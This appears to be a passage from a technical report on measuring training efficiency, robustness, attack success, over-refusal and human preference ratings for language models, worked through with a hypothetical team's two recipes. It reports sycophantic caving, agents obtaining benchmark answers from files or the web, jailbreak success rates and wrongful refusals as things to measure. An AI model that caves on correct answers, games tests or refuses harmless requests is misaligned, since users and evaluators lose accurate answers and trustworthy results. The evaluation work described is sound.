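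If the team uses the same generated text for four training runs, a quarter of the compute used to generate it counts toward each run. B then needs 3.47 × 10²² operations per run, a saving of 28%. With two runs, the saving would be 20.4%, just enough to pass the 20% rule. The team has to count only the runs it actually plans, since anyone can make the generation compute per run look negligible by assuming enough reuse.

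The team also has to count the compute used to generate text it discarded. If it kept only half of what the larger model wrote, generation takes twice as much compute, and the saving over four runs falls from 28% to 20%. An error of 0.01 in A's curve could lower the saving from 28% to 19%. The evidence that B saves compute is therefore good but not conclusive.

This assumes that the larger model already existed. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 12 times as many operations as recipe A. If the team trained one only to generate recipe B's data, B would save nothing over any plausible number of runs. If another company had released the text for free, the team itself would save 35%, but calling the method 35% more efficient would be misleading because the other company did part of the computation.

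### Public tests of training speed

MLPerf Training, from the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train a model to a target quality (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*). In its main division, the rules fix the model and the data, so companies compete on hardware and software. The latest round, version 6.1 of November 2026, had seven tests. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its new Vera Rubin chips did between 1.4 and 2 times as much work per chip as its previous generation. The figure was highest for pre-training the language model DeepSeek-V3 and lowest for a new test of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces its successful attempts. The tests used different numbers of chips, but the results suggest that a speedup in one stage of training may not carry over to another.

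The fastest system is not necessarily the most efficient. The best time on DeepSeek-V3 in that round came from 10,240 of the older chips, even though each new chip did twice as much work. The targets are also modest. In the June round, NVIDIA finished the same test in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 chips, or 276 chip-hours, while fully training a model of that size takes weeks. MLPerf is quite useful for choosing a computer system but of little use for choosing between training recipes.

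AlgoPerf is closer to the team's problem. Everyone trains the same networks on the same hardware and competes only on the training algorithm. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) describes the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Each entry had to train eight networks, for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, to a target score within a time limit. The organisers also tried the entries on altered versions of some networks. An entry that was too slow on an altered version lost its score for the original, which discouraged entrants from tailoring their methods to the original networks.

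Entrants could choose between two sets of rules for tuning. Under the first, the organisers tried each entry with five different settings and counted only the fastest attempt. They repeated this five times and took the median. Under the second, an entry had to find its own settings, and time spent searching counted as training time. The winner under the first set of rules trained about 28% faster than its baseline, and the winner under the second trained about 8% faster than its own. On the seven tasks that both winners completed, the first winner was about 24% faster than the second, but its time does not include the other four attempts.

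AlgoPerf also shows that average speedups can overrate an entry that fails on many tasks. One entry ranked third by this measure despite earning a valid score on only four of the eight tasks, because the calculation counted each failure as a success just after the time limit. In the official ranking, an entry instead scores higher the more tasks it completes and the closer it comes to the fastest time on each.

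The NanoGPT speedrun is a less formal contest in which entrants can change almost anything except the goal and the hardware. According to a copy of the rules at Ecosyste.ms, they train a network to a loss of at most 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and then to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026, and Yiping Wang (2026) reported one of 77.34 seconds in June, about 35 times as fast as the starting time.

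The gains come from many changes to the network, the arithmetic and the training method. Some may help only with this small model, this text and this machine, but others have spread. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a far larger model, with a method based on Muon, which the speedrunners adopted early.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Few developers can afford to train every candidate recipe at full size, so most choose based on small runs. Magnusson and colleagues tested how often this leads to the right choice of training data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. This was true for about 80% of pairs when the small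 models had 150 million parameters, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, each 150-million-parameter run needed about 2% of the operations of a 1-billion-parameter run.

Fitting scaling curves to runs of several sizes should in principle do better, because it can predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach, and none gave better decisions for the same compute. But their largest models had only 1 billion parameters, so the 80% may not hold for predictions about the much larger models that companies deploy.

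The benchmark matters as much as the size of the run. Heineman and colleagues define two quantities to explain why:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, over models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation ÷ average score, over the last few checkpoints of one run

A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio separates models' scores by more than those scores fluctuate. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted how often small runs gave the right answer, but their ratio did fairly well (a correlation of 0.79).

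Heineman and colleagues tried three ways to raise the ratio. One was to average each model's score over its last few checkpoints, which increased the share of correct decisions from 68.9% to 71.3%, using the average of 30 benchmarks. Another was to keep only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios, which improved decisions by 2.6 points over the whole test. They suggest that a poor ratio may also indicate faulty questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because MMLU has 57 subjects and about 7 would overlap by chance.

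The largest gains came from scoring small models by how much probability they give to the correct answer, rather than by whether they answer correctly. This score can show progress even in a model that never solves a problem. The change raised the share of correct decisions from 46% to 77% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 68% to 95% on MBPP, a programming test.

It is less clear that these decisions select the data that makes a large model more accurate. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability a small model gave to the correct answer predicted this on programming tests but not on mathematics. The mathematics predictions succeeded only when the researchers also judged the large models by probability instead of accuracy. A developer who made that change would learn which data led a model to give the reference solution a higher probability, but would still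 not know which data produced a model that solves more problems.

Small runs would have helped the invented team screen its data for loss before committing to a full run. The team could not have learned much from them about caving, which it can measure only in a model that can answer the questions and hold a conversation.

### Why claimed speedups shrink

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its parameters. AdamW has long been the standard, but many papers claim that a replacement reaches the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives after tuning all eleven with equal care. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did.

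"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" traced much of the claimed advantage of other optimizers over AdamW to poorly tuned baselines. Several earlier papers had based their AdamW settings on GPT-3's. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. A paper that tuned its own optimizer but not AdamW could therefore report a twofold speedup without having found a better optimizer.

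Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best speedup was about 1.4, on models of around 100 million parameters, and it fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. In the team's terms, the saving falls from 29% to 9%, so an optimizer that would easily pass the 20% rule in a small experiment would fail it on a larger model. Even the 9% is optimistic, because the faster optimizers do somewhat more work per token, which is not reflected in the token counts used by Wen and colleagues. They put that extra work at under 10% with good software, but 10% would cancel a speedup of 1.1.

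Results beyond that size are uncertain. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, yet Moonshot chose a variant of Muon for Kimi K2. The amount of data may explain some of the difference. The prediction was for about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of training compute, and the advantage of optimizers like Muon tended to grow with more data. Muon was the best optimizer at up to four times that amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Recipe A uses 125 tokens per parameter, about six times the rule of thumb, so the team should not rely on comparisons at 20.

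When comparing two training methods, it is better to equalise the effort spent on tuning than to give both methods identical settings. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. AlgoPerf gives every entry the same small number of tuning attempts, which shows how methods perform when tuning is limited. Wen and colleagues instead tuned each method until they found no further improvement, to show how well it can do.

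The team has used recipe A for a long time and presumably tuned it well, so a weak baseline is not the main risk. Recipe B may have had less tuning, in which case the comparison could understate its saving. If the team plans to use B for larger models, it should be more concerned that the saving may shrink with scale. It can check this by measuring the saving at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. If the saving falls from 45% to 40% to 35%, the team should expect less than 35% from a bigger model.

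### Failed runs and reinforcement learning

Measurements of a record or a final training run leave out the experiments that came before it. The 81.2-second speedrun record improved on the previous one by 0.6 seconds after what djdumpling describes as dozens of failed experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and mostly restricts changes to the optimizer and its settings. They did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a saving of 2%. If each experiment used about as much compute as one ordinary run, it would take 500,000 further runs of the same small model to save as much compute as the search used. The search could still be worthwhile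 if the discoveries also work on large models, where 2% of a single run may exceed the compute used for the whole search.

Suppose B's developers needed 50 more trial runs than A's, each training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. Together, those runs took 6 × 10²¹ operations. If we spread these operations over the same four training runs as the generated text, the saving falls from 28% to 25%.

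Reinforcement learning can change the total more. Wen and colleagues note that pre-training made up over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3, and that the reinforcement learning that turned it into the reasoning model R1 cost comparatively little. Those models date from around the start of 2025, and developers have since relied more on post-training. The usual formula has to change for this stage because the model first generates its attempts, which takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which takes 6.

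If each of the team's models generated and trained on 200 billion tokens of attempts, this would add 8 × 8 billion × 200 billion, or 1.28 × 10²², operations to each recipe. B's compute saving over all of training would then be 22%. If B's model needed 25% more of these tokens to reach the same score, the saving would be 17%, and B would fail the rule even though its pre-training used less compute.

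### Equal loss, different models

A recipe can also reach the target sooner because its training data resemble the test. The generated text in recipe B might share the style of benchmark questions or even contain copies of them, a form of contamination. Resemblance to the test can also affect measures based on probability. Magnusson and colleagues found that the total probability a small model gave to all the listed answers, including wrong ones, was among the best predictors of which data would do well. They suggest that this total may reflect how much text about the subject the model was trained on. The team should measure loss on several kinds of human-written text that neither recipe used, and check that B's saving is similar on each. If B saved 35% on encyclopedia articles but nothing on conversations, a single average would hide the difference.

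Even when the test text is well chosen, two models with the same loss can behave differently, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens are unrelated to any given behaviour. In the experiments on models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, reached a lower loss than AdamW, but their average benchmark scores were 66.98% and 66.70%, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. Differences that small may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the lower loss improved benchmark scores.

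The invented team's two models have the same loss, but after post-training, model B caves more often than model A. B's 28% saving therefore applies only to reaching that loss. To claim a saving in producing an equally good assistant, the team would have to find how much extra post-training B needs to match A's caving rate and include it in B's total.

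## Measuring robustness to rewording, new conditions, repetition and attack

The team measured caving rates using one wording of the objection, in short English conversations with users who meant no harm. Once the model is in a product, users will object in their own words, write in other languages, repeat questions on different days and sometimes try to misuse it. A model that is robust to one of these changes may not be robust to another, so each needs its own test.

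| What changes | Test design | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, format or details that should not matter | Several variants of each item, with a check that they mean the same | Average, spread and worst variant |
| Topic, language, length of conversation or tools | Matched items under familiar and new conditions | The drop under each new condition |
| Nothing | The same item several times | Success at least once, and success every time |
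| A user tries to get harmful help | Harmful requests at a stated level of effort, plus harmless ones that look similar | Attack success rate, and the rate of wrongly refused requests |

### Writing variants that keep the meaning

To test robustness to harmless changes, evaluators swap names, add typing errors, alter the layout, reorder the options of a multiple-choice question or reword the whole item. Software can make most of these changes mechanically. For example, it can put the correct option in each position equally often, so that a model gains nothing by habitually choosing the first one.

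Rewording is harder to automate safely because a fluent paraphrase can change the task. In an example from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a question asks for two terms used to describe weather. The paraphrase turned one option, "wind direction and amount of erosion", into a description of how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows, which is no longer a pair of terms. Language models still usually do the rewording because there are so many items. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model wrote five versions of each of nearly 54,000 benchmark questions.

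A paraphrase can also make the task easier. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One reworded version names France and Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a fairly strict procedure to avoid such problems:

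1. GPT-4.1-mini writes several paraphrases of each question.
2. Software discards any that share 80% or more of their words with the original, because a near-copy tests very little.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checks whether each remaining version asks for exactly the same information.
4. A different model checks that the original implies the paraphrase and that the paraphrase implies the original.

Human annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the procedure on 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a similar 96.9–98.0% for its own automatic check. These rates are good enough for average scores but not for worst-case scores. If 3% of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has five, about 14% of questions have at least one faulty version, so someone should read the variants behind any surprising failure.

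The hypothetical team has to reword its objection, "I don't think that's right". It could fairly substitute "Hmm, that looks wrong to me", but not "My teacher told me otherwise", which adds a reason, or "Isn't it Sydney?", which names an answer. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer makes a large difference.

### Average, spread and worst case

Average accuracy can hide most of the effect of rewording, because answers that become wrong are offset by others that become right. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions, with deliberate randomness turned off. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 percentage points, but on up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, GPT-3.5's accuracy was only 2.3 points lower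 when scored by the most common result than on the original wording, but its result (correct, wrong or no attempt) changed on 21.8% of the questions.

They therefore also report the share of questions a model gets right on at least one wording and the share it gets right on every wording. The gap is a useful measure of instability, but it grows with the number of wordings, so it can be compared only between models tested on the same ones.

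Newer and larger models still have the problem. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied many kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in score within each kind. Changes to single words, such as typing errors and stray spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5% and GPT-5's by 9.3%, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 0.4% and 5.7%. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrases may be easier for models than text written by people, because paraphrasing standardises the language. If so, a test that uses only such paraphrases will make models look more robust than they are.

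A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Some of this may be chance, since each condition had only one run. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes two controls. Evaluators can run the unchanged prompt repeatedly to see how much answers vary anyway. If they suspect that a particular change has a special effect, they can compare it with an ordinary paraphrase that alters about as much of the text.

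Suppose the team writes four more objections. Across the five wordings, A's corrected caving rates are 9, 11, 11, 12 and 13%, and B's, in the same order, are 12, 14, 16, 17 and 22%. The average gap is still 5 points, but B's rates span 10 points and A's only 4. A team that tried only one wording could have found a gap as small as 3 points or, with the worst wording, as large as 9. Because the highest of five noisy measurements tends to be too high, the team should test the worst wording again on fresh questions before reporting its rates.

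### GSM-Symbolic and the trouble with altered numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K into templates. Each template had blanks for names and numbers, and rules that kept the answers sensible. Software confirmed that each template reproduced the original answer, and people read ten samples from each. The templates were used to generate 50 versions of each problem, giving 50 parallel tests of 100 problems.

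Scores varied considerably across those tests, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on typical new versions, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

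The best and worst of 50 measurements typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of 2.7 points that Qiu found for similar draws of 100 problems would be enough to produce a range of 12 points. The standard deviation is a better measure of spread than the range because the range gets wider as the evaluator adds variants.

Later work has also cast doubt on the drop in average scores. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for differences in difficulty between problems, and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, so the templates had changed the arithmetic as well as the surface details. After allowing for this, 4 of the 8 changes were no longer significant. With only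 100 original problems, the test could have missed real drops in the other 12 models. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so neither study shows much about current leading models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran a test that the retest did not cover. They added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Recognising irrelevant information is a different kind of robustness from handling rewording, so its results belong in a separate row.

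### Does robustness follow from accuracy?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust to harmless changes largely by getting better at a task. If so, evaluators could skip much of this testing. They ran nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging whether film reviews were positive to graduate-level science. They tested each example in 24 configurations, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

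Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On the film reviews, accuracy was 95–97% and robustness was 81–94%. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get all 24 attempts right only 48% of the time, so chance alone would not produce such consistency. In separate results from a benchmark of questions about tables, accuracy and robustness had a correlation of 0.91.

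The comparison with chance is weaker than it looks because it assumes that every review is equally difficult. A model that always gets the easy reviews right and always gets a few hard ones wrong would easily beat chance. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate. On the table benchmark's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness (63%).

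Much of the 92.4% probably comes from the difference between easy and hard datasets. Average accuracy was 97% on the film reviews and 45% on the science questions. Someone choosing between two models compares them on the same task, where accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two OpenAI models had accuracy within one percentage point of each other, but gpt-oss-120b was robust on 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on only 56%.

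Rabanser and colleagues found no clear relation between task difficulty and robustness, but their finding applies mainly to faulty tools and changed data formats, and they note robustness to rewording as an exception. The claim may well still be right about rewording on tasks that models have nearly mastered. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. That seems reasonable for deciding whether a model is ready for an easy task, but not for choosing between recipes A and B, whose accuracy may be almost the same. Their experiments also left out closed models, deliberate attacks and tool use.

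### New topics, languages, long conversations and tools

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer used to train or test a model and the conditions in which people use it. Unlike a rewording, a shift may make the task itself harder, so the evaluator needs items matched for difficulty to isolate the effect of the new conditions.

To test new topics, the team can split its questions by whether recipe B's generated training text covered the subject. Suppose the gap in caving between B and A is 3 points on the two-thirds of questions about covered subjects and 9 points on the third about uncovered ones. The average gap is still 5 points, but users who mostly ask about uncovered subjects would notice a much larger difference.

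Test questions are easier to match across languages. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate 100 mathematics templates into 14 other languages. The translators changed currencies, units and cultural references to suit each language but kept the solution steps. According to their statistical model, a language model with 32 billion parameters performs in Marathi like one with 10 billion in English. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for languages with little text on the web, but did little for languages whose grammar is unlike English grammar.

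The same calculation predicted a model's score in a language left out of the data to within 6.0 points on average, and to within 4.2 with results from ten templates in that language. This helps developers who can't run a full test in every language. But the calculation explained only 23% of the variation in how individual models did in each language, and all the models were open-weight. The team could use it to choose which languages to test, but not to assume that A and B would lose the same amount in each.

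To test long conversations, the team can put the same question and objection at the start of a conversation and again after twenty turns on other subjects. The difference between the two caving rates is the effect of length. Repeated objections are a different case, because each one gives the model another chance to cave. Even if length had no effect, a model with an independent 5% chance of caving at each objection would have about a 40% chance of caving at least once in ten objections.

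Agents also depend on tools that fail or change. Rabanser and colleagues tested this on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They made tools return errors, and in separate runs they renamed data fields and changed formats, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". They measured robustness as accuracy under the new conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on both tests.

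The fault results may overstate the agents' robustness. The test software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the published outline of the code, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.20 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned a fault to the agent. Rewording the instructions separated the models more clearly, especially on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a request can start an entirely different search.

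### Success once and success every time

If a model succeeds in 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k is relevant to someone who can check the results and keep the best, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended needs pass^k.

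The 43% assumes that every task has the same 90% chance of success. If a model instead always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth, its average would also be 90%, but so would its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a randomly chosen task. This second model is much easier to manage, because its developer can find the tasks it fails and keep it away from them. Raising the average success rate to the power k therefore gives only a lower limit for pass^k. To measure it properly, the evaluator runs each task several times and calculates

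pass^k for one task = ways to choose k of the successful runs ÷ ways to choose k of all the runs

and then averages over tasks. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, this is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. For τ-bench they used only the 26 of 50 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found no errors. They measured the consistency of outcomes for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. This is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four of five succeed, and 0 for an even split. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the mistake, which readers had pointed out.

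Even with the corrected formula, models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. On the two benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness but 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. That consistency score also includes variation in the agent's actions and costs, which may not matter to a user who only wants the right result.

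The audit behind the tracker also found that agents could get GAIA's answers, sometimes from a file in their working directory and sometimes from copies on the web. An agent that looks up the answer every time appears perfectly consistent. The researchers blocked access to both sources before the final runs.

For the caving test, the team holds five separate conversations about each question. A's model keeps its correct answer in 88.75% of conversations and B's in 83.75%. If every question were equally likely to cause caving, A's model would keep its answer in all five conversations on 55% of questions and B's on 41%. Suppose the measured shares are higher, at 74% and 62%, because caving is concentrated on certain questions. B's model still withdraws a correct answer at least once on 38% of questions, compared with 26% for A's.

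### Attack success rate and the attacker's effort

Some users deliberately try to get a model to help with something it should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which they succeed. It means little unless the evaluator also reports how many attempts the attackers made per request, how much time, money and skill they had, and what access they had to the model. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

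As with repeated tasks, models with the same average can fail in very different patterns. Suppose the team makes 100 attempts on each of 500 harmful requests, and both models comply in 1% of attempts. All of the failures of A's model come from 8% of the requests, so its developers could study those requests and perhaps fix the weakness. B's model complies at least once with 45% of the requests. The team should plot the share of requests that have succeeded at least once against the number of attempts, because the success rate for a single attempt would make the models look equally safe.

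Before 2024, researchers tested attacks on different requests and scored them in different ways, so their success rates were hard to compare. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provided a shared set of 510 harmful behaviours and a shared scoring method. It also standardised the length of the models' answers, because longer answers have more room for harmful content. Fixed attack sets like this understate how vulnerable a model is to attackers who adapt to it.

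AILuminate, from MLCommons, is a broader test of how chat systems respond to hazardous requests. Its first full version, released in December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard and keeps some prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. It grades a system by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference built from openly available models. "Good" means roughly as safe as the reference, so the grade is relative. In 2025, MLCommons added a draft test that measures how much less safe a system becomes under attack. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with tools and measures how much of a harmful task they carry out.

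### Useless answers that count as harmful

A model that does not refuse has not necessarily helped. It may give a vague answer, a wrong one or nonsense. StrongREJECT (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some attacks owed their high published success rates to graders that counted nearly any reply other than a refusal as a success. Attacks that got past a model's refusals also tended to make its answers worse. The benchmark's own grader gives a refusal 0 and scores other replies from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are:

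score = (specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8

A reply that gets 2 for each scores 0.25, but a grader that checked only for refusals would count it as a complete success. Usefulness is the right standard for dangerous instructions but not for every harm, because a badly written attack on a religious group is still abusive.

Grading mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge model wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, it will flag at least one of 100 safe answers 99.4% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. A safe model tested 100 times on each request would then seem to answer nearly every request unsafely. The team therefore has experts confirm a flagged answer before counting it as a successful attack, and check a sample of the unflagged answers.

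### Harmless requests that the model refuses

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so every test of attacks needs a companion test of over-refusal. The companion test should use safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, because hardly any model refuses random harmless requests, such as a request for a recipe. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 such prompts, including a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, along with 200 prompts that a model should refuse. Graders should record partial refusals separately, because a model can agree to help and then leave out the part the user needed.

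Suppose that in ordinary use A's model answers 5% of plainly harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless requests that look suspicious, while B's model answers 2% and refuses 6%. (Refusal rates may be higher in tests that a model can distinguish from ordinary use.) If a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones that look suspicious, switching from A to B would prevent 30 harmful answers and add 400 wrongful refusals. The switch would be worthwhile if those 30 answers could have helped someone build a weapon, but not if they were mostly rude jokes. The team should therefore set separate limits in advance for different categories of harm.

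## Using human preferences as a measure of alignment

The caving test works because its questions have known answers. But nobody can write the correct answer in advance for much of what people ask a model, such as how to word a difficult letter to a landlord. Evaluators can instead show people two answers and ask which they prefer. Suppose the invented team does this with ordinary requests, and B's model, which caves more often, wins 55% of the votes. This wouldn't show that B's model is better aligned with its users, because people can prefer an answer that is wrong or bad for them.

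### From votes to ratings

The best-known public source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers opened in 2023. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024.

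Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and some of those pairs rarely meet. To combine results from different pairs, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also suits sports teams. It gives each competitor one rating, and the gap between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. On the scale familiar from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, the formula is

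probability that B beats A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 400))

If A's model has a rating of 1,250 and B's has 1,285, B's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−35 ÷ 400)), or 1 ÷ 1.818, which is 55%. In practice, software works backward from the votes to find the ratings that make them most probable. Arena originally used Elo ratings, which change a little after every vote. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that such running updates never settle on the true ratings, while fitting all the votes together does, provided true ratings exist.

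A single rating per model may not represent voters' preferences accurately, because it assumes that preferences between different pairs of models are consistent with one another. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the ratings imply that A beats C 76% of the time, but real voters may choose differently. Ratings also depend on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 on 30 requests from each of several topics, using a judge model instead of voters. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations.

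Measuring a small gap also takes many votes. With 1,000 votes, the 95% interval for B's 55% runs from 52% to 58%, so the rating gap could be from 13 to 57 points. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. These intervals do not account for the bias from developers submitting several versions and publishing only the best, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises.

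### Live comparisons and reward models

Developers also collect preferences inside their own products. In an A/B test, a developer gives some users a new version of a model and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

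A thumbs-up is an absolute judgement, and people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share also rose among voters who could be tracked by network address, so a change in who was voting does not explain all of the increase. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A team that compares last year's thumbs-up rate for recipe A with this year's for recipe B will therefore probably underrate B. It should collect both sets of ratings in the same weeks, or compare the models side by side.

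Reinforcement learning needs ratings for far more answers than people can read, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes the use of the Bradley–Terry model in reward modeling from its use on Arena. On Arena, the competitors are a limited number of language models, each with thousands of votes. In reward modeling, every answer is a competitor, and most answers appear in only one or two comparisons. The reward model therefore has to predict ratings from the text, and it can learn the raters' mistakes.

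Benchmarks for reward models test whether the models rate better answers higher. RewardBench, an early one, paired one good answer with one bad answer. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases on factual accuracy, staying on topic, mathematics, following precise instructions, safety and ties. Nearly all of them compare one good answer with three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Some of that drop may come from the format. If a reward model prefers the good answer to any one bad answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank the good answer above all three bad ones only 73% of the time.

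How well a reward model scores matters less than whether it trains a better assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting assistants. Malik and colleagues report a high positive correlation for RewardBench 2. But a good score still measures only the reward model, so the team would also have to test the assistants that recipes A and B produce.

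### What preferences offer

Human votes are relevant to alignment because alignment is partly about what people want. They also cover requests that no fixed benchmark would include. When Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's requests by topic, they found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the requests. Because visitors write new requests every day, developers can't train on the exact questions in advance. Evaluators who rely on votes also don't need to define a good answer, which helps when any definition would leave out something users care about.

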